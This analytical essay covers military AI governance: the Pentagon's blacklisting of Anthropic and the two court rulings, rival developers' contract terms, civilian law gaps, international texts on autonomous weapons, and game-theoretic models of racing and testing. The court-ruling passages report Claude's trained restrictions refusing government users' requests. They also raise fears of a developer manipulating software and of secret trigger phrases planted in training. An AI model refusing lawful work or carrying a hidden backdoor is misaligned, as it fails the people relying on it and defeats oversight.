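The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers they command, rather than companies, should decide how to fight, within the law. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Someone can hold this view and still think autonomous weapons are a bad idea.

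The Pentagon also worried about reliability, because commanders need to know that software will keep working throughout an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander defending a base against incoming missiles would not have time to make that call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that government lawyer Eric Hamilton described a fear that Anthropic might go beyond objecting and "manipulate the software".

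Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It objected to autonomous warfare because it believed that Claude could not yet do this reliably and that mistakes could be grave. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise. Experiments with language models in simulated crises and on long tasks give some outside support to Anthropic's judgement about reliability. Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly because it believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei confirmed before the ban that the company had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

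### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Lawfare had noted that no court had interpreted either law, and that the government was not known to have used either against an American company.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the statute | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate an information-technology product |
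| Whether Anthropic fits | No, because the law is aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement about terms | Yes, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, whatever its motives |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

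On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older statute, Section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

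Lin's final ruling in August depended partly on what Anthropic could physically do. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. A deployed model does not change by itself, and to update it Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The two restrictions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

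The government's explanation changed as these facts came out. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of a sabotaged update. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that the only written rationale was a four-page memo, completed after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The memo included a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its criticism.

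Lin probably expected too much of testing in the ruling, which observed that the record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss hidden biases. A good explanation is that no feasible number of tests can rule out a secret trigger phrase that a developer has planted in training. But any developer could plant one, so this danger is no reason to single out Anthropic.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. These restrictions and the disagreement over the military operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering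 prospect" that a model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

This is a fault in a military tool, whatever the developer's intentions, but there is little public evidence of it. The refusals that Lin describes happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. They are weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refuses lawful military tasks. The Pentagon could measure the refusal rate by giving the model a few thousand representative tasks.

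The two judges also had to decide whether the 2018 statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, requires bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic, explains their reading of two verbs in the statute in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). They took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk even if it acts openly and in good faith.

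Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the same list of verbs, together with the statute's history, as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. For example, a company that sells the Pentagon mapping software for 500 users, and whose program blocks the 501st, might fit the majority's definition because it openly declines to allow a use.

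The statute also requires the defence secretary to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. That protects the mapping company only if judges are willing to question the finding. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, proposed a less intrusive measure. Courthouse News reported him saying that if Hegseth feared hidden limits in future versions of Claude, he could simply not buy them. The government argued in the California case that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, when the Pentagon buys another company's product that contains Claude. Lin thought existing rules on subcontractors could deal with this, and found no such reasoning in the original memo.

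The courts split partly because of how the statutes are worded. An open dispute over terms seems closer to "manipulation", as the majority understood the word, than to subversion by an adversary. But on free speech and fair process, the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, and the request was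 still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors and blocks Trump's order at the main agencies that had carried it out.

### Reliability or authority?

If Claude never made mistakes, Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons would largely disappear. Its objection to mass surveillance would mostly remain, and might grow, since the model would make surveillance more effective. The Pentagon would no longer have to fear that Claude might fail without warning, but it would still object to a supplier's veto, because a Claude trained to refuse a mission would then refuse it every time.

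The disputes over surveillance and the veto are mainly about authority, but the dispute over weapons is mainly about reliability, so evidence could narrow it. For instance, Anthropic and the Pentagon might have agreed that the weapons restriction would end for one type of mission once Claude had passed a fixed number of realistic trials under independent testers. They would still have needed to agree on the pass mark, which raises the question of who has the authority to decide how many mistakes are acceptable in war.

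Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, an instruction the government has stopped defending in court.

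The restrictions also gave Anthropic less control than either side suggested. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone told it. It could then have sued or stopped supplying new models, but neither would have stopped an attack already under way.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a statement the next day, it listed red lines close to Anthropic's, including no use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The contract wording it released is looser. It allows "all lawful purposes", and prohibits the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which may not include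 a person's approval at the moment of firing, so the contract could permit some of what Anthropic refused. After public criticism, OpenAI said it had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI also said that its contract refers to the law and the directive as they stood when it signed. If that holds, a looser directive would not loosen the contract. The Pentagon's overdue rewrite of the directive could test this.

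OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep its own security-cleared staff involved. If it does, it can block a request more easily than Anthropic could. The Pentagon still signed, which suggests that it objected more to a company claiming the right to refuse requests than to a company being able to block them. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the work.

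Google's public commitments are more general. Until February 2025, its AI principles ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the revised version, Google drops that list and promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These promises would place few limits on the Pentagon beyond those in "any lawful use".

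Meta lets anyone download and run its Llama models. Its standard policy prohibits military use, but in November 2024 it allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use the models in ways it called responsible and ethical. Meta can't monitor how a model is used on someone else's computers, so it relies on users' assurances even more than Anthropic did.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and a single unpublished clause could change what they mean. But they show that competition weakens a limit set by one supplier. If one company refuses a use and three others permit it, the Pentagon can still go ahead, perhaps with a less suitable model. A legislature can set the same limit for every company.

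### The military gap in civilian law

The EU's AI Act sets limits on AI for civilian users, but Article 2 excludes AI systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. According to the Act's preamble, this is because the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, and because international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

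The exclusion depends on the purpose, not on the technology. Suppose a French company builds software that recognises vehicles in aerial pictures. If it sells the software only to the army, the Act does not apply. If the police later use it to follow suspects, the Act applies to that use. If the company offers one product to both customers, it has to comply with the Act, although the army's use is still excluded. Developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. An army that buys such a model can benefit from this civilian safety work, but the work will not cover battlefield use.

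American law has no equivalent general statute on AI. Its limits on domestic surveillance are older:

- The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to wiretap people inside the United States for intelligence purposes.
- The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally keeps the armed forces out of domestic law enforcement.

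These laws mostly restrict how officials collect information and place far fewer limits on what software may do with it afterwards. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Yet agencies can buy similar location data from commercial brokers, and US intelligence agencies acknowledged in a report declassified in 2023 that they buy a lot of such information.

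Until recently, the cost of analysing personal data limited what anyone could do with it. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to combine one person's purchased location records, social media posts and public documents into a profile. Profiling a million people would keep 1,000 analysts busy for a year. If a language model can produce each profile for 10 cents, the same job costs $100,000. This removes a practical barrier to mass profiling without any change in the law. "Any lawful use" would permit whatever part of this profiling is legal, which is why Anthropic wanted a separate restriction.

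Mass surveillance also has a reliability problem. As in air defence, most alarms can be false because real threats are rare. If a model screens 300 million people for 3,000 who are planning violence, and is right 99 percent of the time, it flags about 3 million innocent people, and only about 1 flag in 1,000 is correct. Better software would reduce the false accusations, but it would not settle whether the armed forces should screen everyone. The Senate's draft rules on military AI would prohibit some surveillance of individuals in the United States.

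### Standards that defence buyers borrow

Civilians also influence the armed forces through technical standards, which spread because buyers find them useful. NIST published a voluntary risk framework in 2023. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for an AI system, describes the setting in which the system will work, measures the risks and acts on the results. A defence ministry can follow those steps for a targeting tool, but the framework does not set an acceptable error rate.

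Claude's record shows how narrow a certificate can be. In June 2025 it received authorisation at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and approval for sensitive but unclassified Pentagon work. Records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cite this as evidence that the Pentagon had seen no security risk in Anthropic. It is good evidence of that, but FedRAMP assesses how well a service protects data, so a model with the highest authorisation could still recommend bombing a school.

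Aviation standards go further into how a system works. DO-178C, the main civilian standard for aircraft software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to test that code. Military programmes use it too. It suits the autopilot on an uncrewed jet, which engineers wrote line by line, but not a neural network that recognises trucks, because no line of code corresponds to "this is a truck". Civilian aviation authorities are still working out how to certify such networks, so defence buyers have no comparable standard to borrow.

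## What have states agreed with one another?

A country's courts, contracts and legislature can restrain its own armed forces but not those of its rivals, so limits that apply to both sides have to come from agreements between states. Governments have agreed several texts on military AI since 2023, but none had created a new legal duty by early December 2026.

| Text | Support | United States | China |
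|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 states at the close, later 45 | No | No |
| UN expert group's text on autonomous weapons, 2026 | 128 states, by consensus | Yes | Yes |

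The expert group's text has the widest support partly because its negotiators cut what some governments would not accept.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States opened its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy to other governments in November 2023. It had 58 endorsements by November 2024, according to *Advancing governance at the nexus of artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025). The declaration covers all military AI, not just weapons. Endorsing states say they should give each system well-defined uses, test it for those uses throughout its life, train its users to resist automation bias, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Most of this was already Pentagon policy, so the United States had to change little, while allies without rules of their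 own got an outline to work from.

The declaration provides for no inspectors or penalties. Its standing under the current US administration is uncertain. A change of president does not cancel it, but in February 2026 the United States declined to endorse a similar text at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits. According to *Background*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the first summit's Call to Action urged states to make responsible use of military AI a priority, and the second summit's Blueprint for Action set out principles on law, human control and accountability. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the United States endorsed both texts, while China endorsed only the first.

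Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third document, the Pathways to Action. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, says that 35 of the 85 states attending the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed it at the end of the meeting. The list of endorsing states in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 and includes Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine.

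The document's 20 non-binding principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and ask states to share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". They also stress risk assessments, robust testing, and training for operators. These principles are sensible, but a ministry could call its testing robust after flying a drone ten times without a failure, even though the drone might still fail one time in four.

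Support may have fallen because the text was more demanding. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, and RSIS thinks the summit lost momentum when its organisers postponed it from 2025. It is hard to tell from one summit how much each of these mattered.

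### Votes in the General Assembly

In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions therefore show what most governments want, but resolutions of this kind are not binding.

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored two resolutions on military AI in general. Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI and encourages governments to keep discussing it. Resolution 80/58, from 2025, calls for three days of informal talks in Geneva, which the UN scheduled for June 2026.

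Separate resolutions deal with autonomous weapons. In 2025, 156 states voted for one that asked the expert group to finish its text "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. In 2026 the number was 163, according to the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A state that has no such weapons gives up little by voting this way, and the Assembly cannot make the states that do have them negotiate.

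### The expert group's text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) regulates particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one that bans blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind every state that accepted it. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block its adoption.

In 2023 the parties told an expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty or another political pledge, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same document for three years.

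The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has two tiers. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects a force cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate.

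The group also agreed on which weapons the text covers. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers meant it for, according to a UN transcript of the group's last evening. A Patriot battery would probably count because it has an automatic mode, even if its crew never used it. Like the US directive, the UN text would not cover a weapon sent against a particular formation that people have picked out, so it too leaves open what a swarm may do when the formation scatters.

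A reliability requirement was added to the text late and did not last. The December draft called on states to test weapons, including through realistic simulations, but did not mention reliability. By July 2026 the draft required that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

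On 3 September, the day before the group finished, In den Bosch said that some delegations did not regard predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability as agreed terms in the laws of war. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that he tried to keep them by adding an explanation of what they meant. The final text dropped all four. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames several states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

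In den Bosch also cut a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

The loss of "reliable" matters less than it may seem, because "adequately" gave testers no pass mark. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a later meeting that the final text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. A force probably could not meet that requirement without measuring error rates. But the deleted words could have made it easier for a testing office to argue for winter trial funding.

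### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding treaty and finishing the talks within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

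Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. However, those states had endorsed versions from before the final cuts, and a majority is not enough under the consensus rule.

In Deen (2026), *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that Russia blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and the parties held the whole conference informally. He says they finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and the parties avoided the word "negotiate".

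They therefore left the main decisions open until 2028, including whether the instrument will be legally binding, prohibit anything or cover testing. A single party could still block the result.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Accounts differ slightly on who was responsible. The Guardian stresses Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well.

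Governments that want a treaty could also write one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single opponent could block the text, but the treaty would not bind states that refused to join. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of the earlier treaties. Rauf thinks the choice will depend on how the next two years go.

### For and against a treaty

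Austria argues that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, which could undermine the law. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it believes they would risk breaking the law in almost any realistic combat. For example, the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, but they may look much like soldiers taking cover. The ICRC also worries that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

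The ICRC wants to limit attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. This would exclude a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it is carrying troops but not after it returns to its ordinary route. The proposal would also make testing easier, because engineers can measure how often a drone recognises a tank but can't tell from a picture of a parked bus whether it will carry troops.

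Opponents say existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient. Lex International, a campaign funder quoted in AFP's report *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026), also counts India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

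Türkiye gave the most detailed reasons. It accepted the expert group's text only on the understanding that it created no new obligations and would not become the basis for a treaty. It also said that human control should not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that nothing in the text should force a state to share source code or training data.

Much of the draft repeats existing law, as its opponents say. An attack on civilians is illegal whatever weapon is used. But existing law is much less specific about what a force must know before it uses a weapon. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but neither Türkiye nor the United States has joined it. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy, which it can change. Türkiye put on record that it did not accept the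 text's mandatory wording as proof of rules that bind every state. So even the duty to review a weapon, let alone to test it, is less settled than the claim that existing law is enough suggests.

Russia's point about reducing harm may also prove correct for some weapons. A drone that accurately attacks only tanks might kill fewer civilians than artillery fired at the same village. But Russia offered no test results to show this, and a treaty that limited autonomous weapons to military objects would still allow that drone.

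### What a testing office could do with these texts

Suppose a testing office had to apply these agreements to the armed version of the reconnaissance drone. The clauses below marked "UN draft" come from the December 2025 version, and the expert group later changed some of the wording.

| Clause | What testers could do | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the area, duration and number of attacks (UN draft) | Try to make the drone exceed each limit | The limits |
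| Be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner" (UN draft) | Send the order many times and time the response | How fast is fast enough |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters (UN draft) | Compare its settings before and after each flight | Which changes are significant |
| Anticipate and limit the effects (UN draft) | Have commanders predict the result of each trial, then compare | How accurate the predictions must be |
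| Test for well-defined uses (Political Declaration) | Write down the conditions and run trials in each | The acceptable failure rate |
| Carry out robust testing (Pathways to Action) | Almost any trial would do | The conditions, number of trials and pass mark |
| Have due regard for ethical considerations (UN draft, later cut) | Nothing measurable | What would count as a breach |

If the drone flies at 30 metres a second, it travels 60 metres when an order takes two seconds to take effect and 3.6 kilometres when it takes two minutes. Either delay might be "timely", depending on how close the nearest village is.

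The draft accepts self-deactivation as an alternative to an order from a person, so a timer would be enough for a drone that loses its radio link. The US Senate's draft framework leaves it unclear whether a timer would be enough.

Limits on area, time and number of attacks are the easiest clauses to implement, because a run-time monitor can enforce them. Over the crowded town, where the drone flagged 50 civilian vehicles and 19 enemy ones, a limit of three attacks would cap the damage at three vehicles. If the drone chose at random among its alerts, about two of the three would still be civilian on average.

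Carrying out the clauses on responsibility takes administrative work more than testing. At a workshop before the A Coruña summit, experts tried out a chart that assigns roles at each stage of a system's life. HCSS (2026), the Dutch think tank that co-hosted the workshop, explains that the chart shows who is responsible, who is accountable, and whom they must consult or inform. An auditor could check whether a ministry has filled in such a chart for the drone, but could not check a general statement that humans remain responsible.

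The December draft also says states "must" have internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law. A ministry could carry out this requirement, which goes further than the US directive because the directive requires no central reporting. But it would leave out many of the near misses that the US Senate's proposed repository would collect.

### Pledges on nuclear weapons

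In 2022 Britain, France and the United States said they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States put the same language into its first draft of the Political Declaration in February 2023. It removed the clause before the launch that November because talks with allies suggested the subject needed "much more discussion", according to Su and colleagues.

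The clause reappeared in the Blueprint for Action in Seoul. The nuclear-armed states that endorsed it were Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had stated this position jointly. Su and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that it remained to be seen how the two governments would put it into practice, especially under President Trump.

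Support has weakened since then. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on General Assembly resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in nuclear forces. The Pathways to Action of 2026 leaves out human control of nuclear weapons, although an international commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a binding agreement on it. The earlier pledges still stand, since a government may support human control and still object to a particular resolution. But RSIS thinks nuclear powers do not want outsiders to set conditions on their arsenals.

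The pledges also differ in scope. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The British, French and American wording includes "informing" that decision, so it could cover software that warns of an incoming attack. Engineers inside a nuclear force could check the narrower pledge by confirming that no signal can launch a missile unless a person acts. They would find it harder to say how much human involvement the broader pledge requires in a warning system that combines data from hundreds of sensors.

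A person at the end of the process is a limited safeguard if the warnings are unreliable. Suppose warning software raises one convincing false alarm a year, and officers recognise 99 out of 100 of them. Over ten years, they still have a nearly 10 percent chance of believing at least one. Su and colleagues therefore want governments to go beyond having a "human in the loop" and specify how much human control is necessary and which uses of AI are unacceptable.

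Those limits would have to extend to some conventional weapons. If AI helps one side find and destroy the other's mobile missile launchers, the other side has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. A person could decide to fire without any help from AI, and none of the pledges would prevent it.

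## Why would a state keep to norms that a rival may break?

No text that states have agreed on military AI penalises a country for skipping tests. Thorough testing of a drone can take a month, so a rival that skips it can have its drones at the front a month sooner. Commanders who expect this have a reason to cut their own testing, and the rival's commanders can reason the same way.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the result a "race to the bottom" on safety. The pressure is strongest just before and during wars. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that it may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven technologies to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Haste can therefore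 reduce a force's military strength as well as its safety.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) points out that rivals may cut testing if they believe they are in an AI arms race, even if they are wrong. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre thought worries about such a race were overblown, partly because military spending on AI was modest. That argument is weaker now that the Pentagon has requested about $54 billion for a single autonomous warfare group.

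### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competitors would give up to be first. In its model, $n$ teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and $1 - e$ if a competitor's AI works, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

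If nobody knows anyone's capability, every team chooses the same $s$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. However, the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1 case in $n$ that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

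with a maximum of 1. For two teams with µ = 1 and full enmity ($e$ = 1), $s$ is 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely, while having five teams at full enmity raises it to 80 percent.

If the two hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader cuts safety when the other team is close behind. This seems to favour secrecy, but in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ partly because the teams in the older model choose only once, so they cannot reward each other's restraint. Rivals might do best to reveal how they test their weapons but not how good the weapons are.

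The 2013 model fits most weapons poorly. It has only one winner, but an army that fields its drones a month after a rival can still use them. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that only the careless competitor suffers. This choice of assumption greatly affects the results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous catastrophe may deter nobody if everyone shares it, because each side expects to suffer no matter whose system fails, so the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision about whether to go first.

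Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that military superiority is not the same as security, because it may deter attacks but cannot deter accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to other countries, whose safety standards are likely to be lower. He therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk that armed forces lose control of what they build.

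### When rushing pays

Suppose a state gains 3 units of value by fielding a drone early, and loses $F$ units if the drone fails. An untested drone fails with probability 0.30 and a tested one with probability 0.05, so skipping the tests adds an expected loss of 0.25$F$. If $F$ is 10, the extra loss is 2.5, and skipping the tests is the better choice. If $F$ is 20, the extra loss is 5, and the state should test even if nobody requires it. The two choices are equal at $F$ = 12.

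To include the rival, suppose that whatever one side gains by being first, the other loses, and that the advantage disappears if both rush. The state's expected results are then:

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ = 10, state tests | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| $F$ = 10, state rushes | 0 | −3 |
| $F$ = 20, state tests | −1 | −4 |
| $F$ = 20, state rushes | −3 | −6 |

At $F$ = 20, the state is better off testing, regardless of what the rival does. A rival that breaks the norm harms the state, but copying the rival would leave the state even worse off. Human control over nuclear launches may be a norm of this kind. Horowitz and Scharre point out that if a state wants such control for its own reasons, it may not need to verify that others have it too. However, a state may want automatic retaliation if it fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union's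 Perimeter system reportedly provided this in part.

At $F$ = 10, the state gains 0.5 by rushing, whatever the rival does. The rival has the same incentive, but if both rush, each ends up with −3, compared with −0.5 if both test. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to test would help both sides if each could trust the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that competition in advanced AI has this structure, partly because states may overestimate what they gain by racing. In this example, if being early is really worth 2 instead of 3, the state no longer gains by rushing at $F$ = 10.

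States do not always act on their own interest in testing. Before the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, the United States had good reason to repair its faulty identification equipment but did not. Officials get credit for meeting delivery dates and do not share the risk to pilots. Requiring a named official to approve the test results brings that official's interests closer to the state's.

Norms matter most when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a failure does 20 units of harm, 8 to the state and 12 to civilians in a neighbouring country. By rushing, the state gains 3 and expects to lose 2, for a net gain of 1, while the neighbouring country's expected loss rises by 3. That country could remove the state's incentive to rush by raising the state's own loss from a failure above 12, for example by closing its air bases to the state's forces after an accident.

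Faster testing also weakens the motive to rush, because the main benefit of skipping tests is the time saved. If better simulators halved the testing time, the value of skipping might fall to 1.5, and a state would do better to test whenever its loss from a failure exceeded 6. The state in the last example would then test even without pressure from its neighbours.

Run-time monitors can have the opposite effect. Say a monitor halves both failure rates, to 0.15 for an untested drone and 0.025 for a tested one. Skipping the tests then adds an expected loss of only 0.125$F$, so a state does better by rushing whenever $F$ is below 24. At $F$ = 20, a state that used to test now rushes, and its risk of failure rises from 5 to 15 percent. A ministry that adopts monitors therefore needs a firm rule that they do not replace tests.

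### Why software is hard to verify

An agreement to test does not need perfect verification. At $F$ = 10, a state that secretly skips the tests gains 0.5. If the rival finds out and both sides then skip testing for the next generation of drones, the state that cheated loses 2.5. A one-in-five chance of discovery is therefore enough to cancel the gain.

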